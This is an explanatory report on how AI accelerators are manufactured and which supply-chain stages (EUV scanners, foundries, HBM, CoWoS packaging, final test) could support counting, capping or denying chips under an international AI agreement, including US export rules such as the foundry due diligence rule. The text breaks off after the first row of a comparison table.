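# Counting and Capping AI Accelerators: Which Points in the Chip Supply Chain Serve Best

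## How an AI accelerator is made and who makes each part

An AI accelerator is a chip package whose main job is to train or run AI models in data centers. Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips, are the best known. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same work. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. *AI chips*, a running index of the group's findings, reports that the amount of newly sold computing power doubles every nine months.

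An international agreement to limit AI computing power would have to establish how many accelerators companies make and where the chips go, and it might also cap production. Inspectors could do this at several stages: the machines that print chips, the foundries that make the processors, the memory makers, the packaging plants, or the companies that design and sell the finished product. Choosing among these stages requires some knowledge of their order and of who carries out each one.

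Such an agreement would focus on hardware because most other ingredients of an AI system are information. Anyone who has a trained model or a new training method can copy it and send it abroad. An accelerator is a physical object that takes months to make and draws around 1,000 watts when running. The leading ones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of them. Epoch AI found that chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists. Few firms can make the parts, and governments already exploit this. The United States, for example, has broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. However, Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025,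 with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### The B300 and the H100-equivalent

Nvidia's B300 is a useful example because by early 2026 it accounted for most of the computing power Nvidia was selling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Nvidia says the package holds two logic dies. A die is a piece of patterned silicon cut from a wafer, and each of these is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Together they have 208 billion transistors, and a very fast link between them lets software treat the pair as one processor. Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the dies. They hold 288 gigabytes in total and supply data quickly enough to keep the dies busy. The whole package can draw up to 1,400 watts.

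Accelerators differ a lot in power, so a plain count of chips can mislead. The usual remedy is to convert them into H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, takes it as the yardstick. One divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies by the number of chips. Nvidia lists 5 petaFLOPS (5 million billion operations a second) for the B300 and 2 for the H100's generation, so:

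1,000 B300s × (5 ÷ 2) = 2,500 H100-equivalents

H100-equivalents compare chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic. For most chips the ratio to the H100 is about the same in any number format, but the B300 is unusually strong at 4 bits, where Nvidia rates it at 15 petaFLOPS and claims 7.5 times the H100's performance. H100-equivalents also leave out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's newer index of how well hardware runs AI agents includes both, and on that index the world's capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. H100-equivalents are fine for adding up different kinds of chips, but they are a weaker guide to what the chips can do.

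### Design and masks

Work on a B300 starts at Nvidia, which owns no chip factories. Its engineers produce files that describe every layer of the chip, using design software mostly from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. AMD works the same way, and both sell to any paying customer that export rules allow. Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centers. Huawei is the largest designer in China, which has a partly separate supply chain.

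A custom chip can have more than one designer. Google sets the overall architecture of the TPU, while the American chip company Broadcom does the physical design, places the manufacturing orders and sells the finished chips to Google (You, Somala and Edelman, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon owns a design house, Annapurna Labs, and also hires two outside firms, Marvell and Alchip.

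The design files then go to a mask shop, which makes the photomasks. Each photomask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and an advanced chip needs dozens of them. The foundry can use the same set for many wafers. The big foundries make most of their advanced masks themselves, and merchant suppliers such as Photronics and Dai Nippon Printing make many of the others. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists photomasks and design software among the parts of the advanced chip supply chain, though both get far less public attention than later stages.

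### Printing the wafer

A foundry makes logic dies to other firms' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the B300's logic dies on a process called 4NP, part of its 5-nanometer family. Production starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. A machine called a scanner projects the mask's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, one die at a time. Other machines then etch the pattern into the surface, add material and prepare the wafer for the next layer. Each wafer spends months in the plant going through these steps.

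The foundry uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest layers, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells EUV scanners, which weigh around 165 tons each. ASML shipped 48 of them in 2025, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments* (2026), which names TSMC, Samsung and Intel among the users. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 standard scanners and planned to raise it by 30% in 2027, to about 85. By October, customers' forecasts for 2027 and 2028 exceeded the company's planned output, according to Nordqvist's *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026). Nordqvist notes that forecasts are not orders, but some buyers were already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030. Chipmakers can also get more wafers from their existing scanners by buying upgrades.

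Outside China, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel run leading-edge logic plants on a significant scale. Analysts often put TSMC's share of the world's advanced capacity at about 90%. Epoch AI, in the methodology for its data on chip components, uses a range of 85% to 95% because the usual figure may include older processes. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, and it is building more in Arizona.

Chips for phones, computers and networking equipment share production lines with accelerators, and in 2025 they took most of the output. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September, citing supply-chain sources, that Nvidia and Apple were still the dominant users of TSMC's advanced production and that Amazon had secured more 3-nanometer capacity for its own AI chips.

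When a wafer is finished, technicians test each die with fine electrical probes and a machine cuts the wafer apart. These steps take one to four weeks. Epoch AI gives typical yields, the share of dies that work, of 50% to 85% for advanced processes. Large dies have lower yields than small ones because each has more area where a defect can occur. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of the size used in the B300. If 70% of them work, the wafer supplies about 42 good dies, enough for about 21 accelerators at two dies each.

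### Memory

HBM comes from a different set of factories. The three companies that make it outside China are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. They produce memory dies on their own wafers, stack the dies and run electrical connections vertically through each stack. Each of the B300's eight stacks has twelve memory dies and holds 36 gigabytes. The memory makers ship tested stacks to the packaging plant.

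HBM is now the most expensive component of an accelerator. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that memory made up around half of designers' component spending in early 2024 and roughly two-thirds by late 2025, partly because each new chip carries more of it. It also describes all three suppliers as effectively sold out and the shortage as likely to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV scanners, which memory makers also need.

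In a shortage, designers buy memory early, so a stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can leave its maker well before it becomes part of an accelerator. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that around half of the share meant for data-center GPUs was HBM waiting to be packaged. That split is only an assumption, but it is consistent with market conditions.

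### Packaging and final test

Advanced packaging joins separately made logic dies and HBM stacks into one accelerator. TSMC's main version of this step is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Machines place the logic dies and HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin wiring layer with far denser connections than an ordinary circuit board. They then mount the assembly on a substrate, which connects it to the circuit board below. Blackwell chips such as the B300 use a variant called CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges carry the densest wiring. If the joining fails, the plant scraps the logic dies and HBM along with the package. Epoch AI estimates yields of 95% to 99% for the older CoWoS-S variant and models somewhat lower yields for CoWoS-L.

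TSMC packages most of the world's advanced accelerators. It doesn't publish its packaging capacity, and outside estimates disagree. Epoch AI, working from industry reports, expected 90,000 to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026 (each wafer carries several packages). *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), a translated report from September, gives 130,000, with a plan to reach 260,000 by 2028. The September figure is probably more accurate, because TSMC has been expanding quickly from no more than 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023.

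Demand has exceeded even this, and some of the work is going to other companies. Companies that assemble, package and test chips for others are called OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test firms). The largest are ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States. According to AsiaAI.FYI, Nvidia and the big cloud companies are turning to Amkor and to UMC, a Taiwanese foundry better known for older chips. Intel offers a rival packaging technology, EMIB. Asked about that competition in July, TSMC's chief executive C.C. Wei pointed to how short CoWoS capacity still was (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Some wafers from TSMC's Arizona plants still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

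After packaging, machines run the complete accelerator in a final test and sort out the units that fail or fall short of specification. OSATs do much of this testing.

### Servers and installation

A tested B300 has to be built into a larger system before it can be used. Nvidia offers it in servers with eight GPUs and in a liquid-cooled rack that combines 72 GPUs with 36 of Nvidia's general-purpose Grace processors. Contract manufacturers, chiefly Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, assemble these systems, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro sell servers under their own names. In its accounting, Epoch AI counts only the logic dies, memory, packaging, substrate and board as part of the accelerator. Network switches, host processors, storage, cooling and the building belong to the data center.

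The rack then goes to a data center, where it may wait for power, cooling or a finished hall. Epoch AI's shipment figures cover delivered chips, whether or not they are running. You et al. allowed for the same delay when they estimated Amazon's stock in early January 2026. They could not confirm that a million Trainium2 chips were running at Amazon's Indiana site, but thought it very likely that Amazon had already acquired that many for it.

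### How long each stage takes

To work out how much memory, packaging and logic each designer used in a given quarter, Epoch AI assumes that the foundry finishes the logic wafers about 10 weeks before the accelerator is sold (range 8 to 14) and that packaging begins about 8 weeks before the sale (range 6 to 10). For a B300 that Nvidia sells on December 1, 2026, TSMC would finish the logic wafer around September 22, then test and cut it. Packaging the dies with memory would begin around October 6 and, together with final assembly and testing, take the eight weeks before the sale.

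These are averages for a product that sells as soon as it is ready, but some chips can sit in stock much longer. Reuters reported that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s, an earlier model, in stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia meant to sell most of them to Chinese buyers once export licenses came through, and that it had finished more than a third of them by mid-2025.

Even without such delays, a finished chip and its parts often fall in different reporting periods. For accelerators sold in a given quarter, Epoch AI assigns about 77% of the logic wafers and two-thirds of the memory and packaging to the previous quarter.

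## Counting, capping and denying: what a control point can do and how to compare them

A control point is a stage of the supply chain where an agreement's rules apply. Inspectors could count what passes through it, and governments could cap its output or deny its product to particular buyers. A stage that suits one of these tasks may be useless for another.

All of these control points deal with chips before anyone installs them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips at this stage to searching for secret data centers, which may be hard to find. New training methods may also let many small data centers work together as a single large one, but the chips all come through a narrow supply chain. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centers but expect tracking chips to be more reliable.

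### Counting

Counting means establishing how many accelerators, or parts for them, a stage has produced and where they went. This requires a unit that can be converted into a number of finished accelerators. Tested packages are the easiest to convert, because one package is one accelerator. Memory stacks are harder, because the number per accelerator varies. According to Epoch AI, a B300 carries eight and Huawei's Ascend 910B carries four, so 800 stacks could mean 100 B300s or 200 Ascend 910Bs. EUV scanners have no fixed conversion rate, since the same machine can print phone processors one week and accelerators the next.

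Counting also needs records that an outsider can check. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) discuss an international registry to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, with a unique identifier on each chip. They think a plant is unlikely in practice to make unregistered "ghost chips", but they mention two ways to look for them: installing instruments on the production line and checking whether the plant has bought materials it did not declare. The acceptable error in a count depends on how many chips already exist.

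### Capping

Capping means holding output at or below an agreed quantity while production continues. It requires a count to show when a plant has reached its limit, legal authority over the plants, and no alternative route around the limit. If governments limited only TSMC's CoWoS lines, for example, designers could send more packaging work to Amkor or redesign their chips for Intel's EMIB. World output might eventually recover, even though the count at TSMC remained accurate.

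Sastry and colleagues consider a "compute quota", a legal limit on the AI computing power manufacturers can produce each year. They list several drawbacks. Prices would probably rise, which would hurt buyers who already struggle to afford chips. Chipmakers might lose profits and would then fight the quota politically. Investment in new plants would fall, and since a plant takes years to build, output could stay low long after governments lifted the limit. A quota would also give governments no new say over who gets the chips, though some buyers could no longer afford them.

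### Denying

Denying means refusing a buyer or country a product altogether, without controlling how much others make. It requires control of sales and a buyer with no good substitute, but it doesn't require anyone to know the total.

The American controls on HBM show how denial differs from a cap. They changed who received the memory but did little to limit how much of it manufacturers made. The controls took effect at the end of December 2024, and Chinese companies stocked up beforehand. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Samsung exported around 7 million stacks to China that December alone. According to Epoch AI, the share of HBM going to companies other than four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) fell from 36% in the last quarter of 2024 to 15% in the first quarter of 2025. But the world market roughly doubled, from $18 billion in 2024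 to $35 billion in 2025, and a good part of the memory that Chinese firms could no longer buy went to the American designers.

Denial can also leave finished chips unsold. When the US restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia had an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 of them on hand. Making them had already used up wafers, memory and packaging. An export rule can block their sale to China, but tracking where they go next would require a count.

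### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of computing power in AI governance into three categories. *Visibility* is the ability to understand who is developing and using AI. *Allocation* is the ability to steer AI by changing how much computing power different actors and projects have. *Enforcement* is the ability to respond when someone breaks the rules.

Counting provides part of visibility. It shows how many chips exist and who has them, but not what they are running. Capping and denying both fall mostly under allocation, where Sastry and colleagues discuss their quota as a way to change the overall pace of AI progress. Denying can also serve enforcement, if governments withhold chips from a country that has broken an agreement. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. Their categories describe what a government wants to achieve, but when choosing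 between a packaging plant and a foundry, it is more useful to ask what someone could do at each. Counting, capping and denying are therefore better terms for this comparison.

Existing proposals combine the functions in different ways. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Six would track chip production, three would control exports of AI chips, and two would cap production. Three of the six that track production would neither control exports nor cap production. Both proposals with a cap would also track production and control exports, as one would expect if a cap can't work alone.

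### Article VI: a draft that combines all three

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the two proposals with a cap. It contains the full text of a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, and Article VI of the treaty deals with chip production.

The article starts with counting. A technical body would coordinate monitoring from the factories that make HBM and logic dies, through testing, packaging, assembly and sale, until the chips reach a declared data center. If it couldn't track a plant, that plant would have to stop making AI chips until acceptable monitoring was in place. This would give plant owners a strong reason to let inspectors in.

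The cap is a separate, optional power. An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, may limit total annual production of AI chips. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could stockpile chips or build spare production capacity, leave the agreement and then develop dangerous AI quickly. The limit would leave room to replace aging chips and expand modestly for approved uses. The council decides by consensus, so either government could block a cap.

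For denial, the draft sets a "presumption of denial" on sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Members could normally sell each other chips, but they would need the council's consensus to sell each other equipment. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory could keep producing chips long after its owner left the agreement. Sending other advanced chips to outsiders would also need authorization. The draft defines these as chips made on a 28-nanometer or more advanced process, which covers far more than accelerators.

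Article VI is a good outline, but it leaves most of the hard parts of counting to annexes that nobody has written. Those annexes would have to specify which chips and plants are covered and how inspectors would monitor them. As a fallback, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could ban all new AI chips if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a halt is feasible because there are so few plants. However, a foundry that makes both accelerators and phone chips would presumably want to keep making the phone chips, and inspectors would then have to check that it made nothing else. Scher and colleagues accept that even a ban would need some monitoring of this kind.

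### Five tests for comparing control points

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make computing power governable: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. These properties don't determine which stage to use, since every stage handles physical goods and most have few suppliers. Five narrower tests are more useful for that choice.

**AI-specificity** is the share of a stage's output that ends up in AI accelerators. It strongly affects how well a cap on total output limits AI. Suppose a stage makes 100 units, 10 of them for AI, and governments cut the total to 80. AI designers could still get their 10 units, or more, by outbidding phone makers. If 90 of the 100 units were for AI, the same cut would leave AI with at most 80, even if every other customer got nothing. At a stage with low AI-specificity, a cap would have to apply only to AI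 products, and inspectors would need a way to recognize them.

**Number of facilities** determines how many places inspectors have to watch, but published figures usually describe companies. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, uses an index that adds the squares of firms' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 (TSMC's 90% share, squared), HBM 4,174 and chip design software 2,030. But one company can run many plants, and two plants owned by two firms would be easier to inspect than ten owned by one. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants probably support TSMC's 5-nanometer process, on which the company makes most AI chips.

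**Observability** is how well inspectors can see what a stage makes and check its records. Scher and colleagues point to the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which for thirteen years allowed inspectors at the gates of former missile plants to weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile. Chips are harder to inspect because a valuable batch fits in a suitcase and, as they acknowledge, it is difficult to tell what a chip does from the outside.

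**Substitutability** is how easily and how soon a buyer can get the same thing from another supplier or by another method. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to CoWoS at a comparable scale or yield. That is fair for now, but packaging capacity can grow quickly. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) puts the wait for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more, whereas Sastry and colleagues say that new foundry capacity takes years and many billions of dollars. A packaging monopoly could therefore erode much sooner than a foundry monopoly. Even ASML's monopoly on EUV scanners has limits, because a foundry may be able to print high-end chips with other equipment, though much less efficiently.

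**Function** is whether a stage can be used to count accelerators, cap them or only deny them. It depends largely on the other four tests and on who has legal authority over the plants. ASML's scanners, for instance, are good for denial because they have a single supplier and would be hard to replace, but they are a poor basis for counting accelerators because they are used to make so many other products.

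### Measuring AI-specificity

The best measurements of AI-specificity come from Epoch AI's study of chip components. It covers logic wafers, HBM and CoWoS packaging, and estimates how much of each went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI had no direct count, so it worked from company accounts, analysts' reports and technical specifications.

Epoch AI estimates the supply of each component differently. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then scales up to include other foundries. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometer wafers. At $20,000 each, that comes to about 400,000 wafers, and a 90% market share implies about 445,000 worldwide. For packaging, Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates of CoWoS capacity. It measures HBM in dollars, using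 memory makers' statements about their sales and market size.

On the demand side, Epoch AI starts with its estimates of how many accelerators each designer sold. It moves each sale back by several weeks to the time when the parts were used, and it adds unsold inventory and chips stranded by export rules. Then it works out the parts needed for each chip, allowing for failures. With 70% of its dies working, a wafer supplies about 21 B300s. If 95% of packages survive assembly, a million B300s need:

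1,000,000 ÷ (21 × 0.95) ≈ 50,000 wafers

That is little more than 1% of a year's leading-edge wafers, which helps explain why AI's share of logic is so low.

Epoch AI has published two versions of the 2025 results. The methodology page gives the four designers about 90% of HBM, 87% of CoWoS and 10% of leading-edge logic. Epoch AI also has a shorter article that puts the shares at over 90%, over 90% and about 12%. The two versions match chips to supply differently:

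| | Methodology page | Shorter article |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers: time before sale | 10 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Logic supply | about 3.8 million wafers | 3.2–3.5 million wafers |
| CoWoS supply | about 640,000 wafers | 580,000–625,000 wafers |
| HBM supply | $35 billion | $31.6 billion |
| Inventory | year-end stock, spread over the quarters when the parts were probably used | change in stock over the year |
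| Unfinished Nvidia chips already in packaging | 70% | 50% |

The 10-week figure starts at a wafer's completion, while the shorter article goes back 16 weeks to its fabrication, so it compares chips sold in 2025 with logic made from about September 2024 to August 2025. Production was lower in that period, so the same demand makes up a larger share of supply. This explains almost all of the difference for logic, since 10% of 3.8 million wafers is 380,000 and 12% of the shorter article's supply is around 400,000. The treatment of inventory matters more for HBM, because designers buy it early and hold it. The methodology page is probably the better guide, since it tracks parts quarter by quarter and includes chips that export rules kept from sale. The gap between 10% and 12% doesn't affect the choice of a control point.

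The estimates are uncertain, so Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs and reports 90% intervals. It names the number of chips each designer sold, the number of parts each chip needs and company inventories as the main sources of error. In about 5% of the simulations, the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the world produced, which is impossible, so some combinations of plausible assumptions must be wrong. Outside estimates are close to Epoch AI's, though. Figures from the market research firm TrendForce for the same four designers add up to 95% of HBM by value. SemiAnalysis's estimate of TSMC's 3-nanometer shipments is somewhat lower than Epoch AI's, which would raise AI's share of logic slightly.

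AI's share of HBM and packaging is probably higher than these figures. The study counts use by other AI chip designers, including Huawei, Microsoft and Meta, as "other". The CoWoS figure also compares demand with capacity, so idle packaging lines make AI's share look smaller. For logic, most of the remainder does go to non-AI uses. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometer wafers than all four designers together.

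The shares can also change quickly. The four designers took 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 and 83% in the second, after TSMC added capacity. Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than these quarterly ones. The designers' share of HBM was only about two-thirds in 2024, partly because Chinese firms were still buying, and reached 97% by the end of 2025. An agreement based on one year's figures could soon be out of date.

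There is no full estimate for 2026 yet. The only release listed in the changelog of Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components Documentation* stops at the end of 2025. AI's share of leading-edge logic has probably risen since then. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected it to grow as new accelerators such as Nvidia's Rubin moved to the 3-nanometer process. Packaging, though, could become less specific to accelerators. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reported a Morgan Stanley forecast that demand for processors to support AI agents would increase AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027. If those are general-purpose server processors, more of the packages leaving TSMC's lines will not be accelerators, and inspectors will have to tell the two apart.

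## Telling AI accelerators from other chips during manufacture

To count AI accelerators, inspectors need a way to recognize them. The foundry knows the size of the die, the packaging plant knows how much memory goes beside it, and no one can measure the finished chip's speed until final test. Each of these features also appears in chips that have little to do with AI.

### What each stage can show

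The manufacturing process and die area are the easiest features to check, because a foundry has to know both to make the wafer. Together they give a rough transistor count. Accelerators have a lot of transistors, with 80 billion in the H100 (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), but processors in high-end desktop computers and gaming cards can have even more.

The circuit layout is a better guide to a die's purpose. Most accelerators devote much of their area to repeated blocks that multiply matrices, the main calculation in neural networks. Those that use HBM also need circuits at the edge of the die to connect to it. An engineer with the layout file could probably pick out most accelerators, but it may be hard to get permission to look. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, found that contracts could stop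 foundries from analyzing a customer's confidential design files, and that it is difficult to judge performance from a design file (BIS 2025). An international agreement could override the contracts, though designers would presumably fight hard to keep inspectors away from such valuable files.

The foundry may also not know what product a die will go into. A customer can order a modest die and then hire an OSAT to combine it with others in a much more powerful package.

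Accelerators are easier to identify at a packaging plant, where staff can see how many logic dies go into a package, how large the package is and how many HBM stacks it holds. An inspector could check all of this without knowing anything about the circuits. HBM is a strong sign of an accelerator but doesn't prove it, since Intel's Xeon Max is a general-purpose server processor with HBM.

At final test, inspectors could measure speed directly. Routine tests mostly look for faults, so inspectors might have to run their own speed tests on a sample of chips. Manufacturers also sell the same die in several products, with different parts switched on, so inspectors would have to test each product separately.

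### Total processing performance

US export rules define advanced AI chips mainly by speed. Their measure is total processing performance (TPP), which adjusts a chip's peak speed for the size of the numbers it handles:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets count this as two operations, so one can calculate TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations per second on a datasheet by the number of bits. BIS uses the speed for ordinary "dense" data and ignores the gains some chips make by skipping zeros. If a chip works in several number formats, BIS uses the one with the highest TPP.

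For Nvidia's B300, the two main candidates are:

8-bit: 5,000 × 8 = 40,000

4-bit: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000

Its TPP is therefore 60,000.

Performance density is TPP divided by the total area, in square millimeters, of the logic dies that use non-planar transistors (the three-dimensional kind found in nearly all advanced processes). If each of the B300's two dies measures about 800 square millimeters, the result is:

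60,000 ÷ 1,600 = 37.5

The main controlled category, 3A090.a, covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. The B300's TPP is more than twelve times the first limit. The density test is meant for smaller chips, which a buyer could use in larger numbers. A 300-square-millimeter chip with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of 6.7 and falls into the category. At 400 square millimeters, its density would be 5.0 and it would fall into a less strictly controlled category. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt from both categories if their TPP is below 4,800.

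TPP gives more weight to 4-bit speed than H100-equivalents do. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, and a B300 counts as 3.75 H100s by TPP but only 2.5 by the usual 8-bit measure. The difference matters when a law sets quantities in TPP. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the American law firm Morrison Foerster, a new US rule requires a license for chips going to data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Reaching that limit would take 750 H100s but only 200 B300s.

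### The foundry due diligence rule

A foundry usually has to rely on the designer to report a chip's TPP, and some designers lie. From October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits, so a dishonest designer could exceed them without triggering the warning. In January 2025, a few months after dies made by TSMC were found in Huawei accelerators, BIS issued what lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule.

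The rule shifts the burden of proof. When a foundry or an OSAT exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. This takes in the main processors of most recent phones and laptops. The exporter has to follow the licensing rules for advanced AI chips unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

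- An approved or authorized designer provides a datasheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, showing that it is outside the category.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the package is below the transistor limit.
- An approved OSAT packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

The transistor limit is 30 billion for the whole package. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no higher limit for 2028, which looks like a drafting error. BIS chose these markers because a foundry knows its own process immediately and can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company.

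A quick way to estimate the number of transistors in a package is to multiply the area of each advanced logic die by the process's maximum transistor density, then add the results. The B300's dies average about 130 million transistors per square millimeter. If that were the maximum for the process, a 200-square-millimeter die would count as 26 billion transistors and pass, while a 300-square-millimeter die would count as 39 billion and fail. The true number may be much lower, since few designs reach the maximum density across the whole die. In close cases, the company can use standard design software to estimate the number more accurately from the layout file.

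BIS initially approved 33 designers and 24 OSATs. The designers include Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Apple and Cerebras. The OSATs include TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which both make and package chips. To join either list, a company must describe its ownership and products and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country can't apply.

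"Authorized designer" is a temporary status for companies that BIS has not yet vetted. These companies must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that BIS considers lower-risk, and they cannot have a parent company in Macau or an embargoed country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry sends to BIS with a vetting form within about a month of the end of each quarter. The foundry's report lists the product names and the quantity of each type of controlled chip it sold. The form covers warning signs such as a customer that is overpaying or a shipping company named as the final destination.

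These reports are close to what an international agreement would need, but foundries have to file them only for authorized designers. Approved designers, which include Nvidia and most of the other large American companies, are exempt. The exemption makes sense for a rule meant to catch smugglers, since BIS has already vetted the big companies, but it would leave most chips out of a count. An agreement could use the same form but would have to require it for every designer.

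### Objections from the industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, asked for an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for training AI. The exemption would spare foundries a lot of paperwork, but a designer can join several small dies into one large processor, much as Nvidia joins two dies in the B300. The association partly conceded this by suggesting that BIS could limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent capability, such as die-to-die connections.

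The association also asked BIS to exempt test chips and multi-project wafers, which foundries use to make prototypes for several customers at once, usually a few hundred dies per design. As a fallback, it proposed a ceiling of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each production run. Such a ceiling seems reasonable for an international agreement too, as long as inspectors record the prototypes and add up repeat orders. A few hundred dies matter little beside the millions of accelerators that companies sell each year.

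Some other objections concern how to verify the count. An OSAT may have to attest to the contents of a final package before the foundry has sent it the wafer, so it can only describe what it plans to make. The association also noted that a company that only tests chips can't confirm the transistor count. Both points are correct, so inspectors should probably treat a foundry's early classification as provisional and check it again after packaging.

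The association also wanted to exclude "dummy" transistors, non-working ones that designers add to make the die's surface more even during manufacturing. They don't make the chip faster, but an inspector would need the layout file to subtract them. It would be simpler to count them and set the limit a little higher.

### Changes in 2026

Under the original rule, designers could be authorized without applying for approval only until April 13, 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process applications. After that date, applicants keep their authorized status for 180 days from when they apply. Unless BIS extends the deadline again, almost no designers should still have this status by about the end of June 2027, and the quarterly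 reports would then cover very few companies.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made a larger change when it took effect on November 19; it is open for comment until January 19, 2027. It keeps the presumption but makes it harder to overcome for some designers' chips. 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026), in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, reports that foundries and OSATs can no longer use a transistor count to clear chips for designers based in, or ultimately owned from, China, Russia and other countries of concern. The same applies to designers from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Only the route for approved or authorized designers remains open for these designers' chips.

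According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese-backed shell companies in Southeast Asia from splitting designs into chips that fall below the transistor limit. In effect, BIS no longer relies on the 30-billion-transistor limit for customers it doesn't trust. An agreement between rival governments would face the same difficulty more often, and would need inspectors to check what happens to dies after they leave the foundry.

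The November rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, an unenforced plan from January 2025 to require licenses for advanced AI chips worldwide. License requirements now depend on the destination, so a misclassified chip would need a license for fewer destinations. This doesn't change the technical definition of 3A090.a.

### Trying the markers on real chips

An export rule can work despite some overlap between accelerators and other products, because officials can grant licenses and exceptions, but a production count needs a clearer separation. The table below applies the three main markers to seven chips, using manufacturers' specifications and rounded TPP values.

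| Chip | Mainly for AI in data centers? | Transistors | HBM? | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | Yes | 208 billion | Yes | 60,000 |
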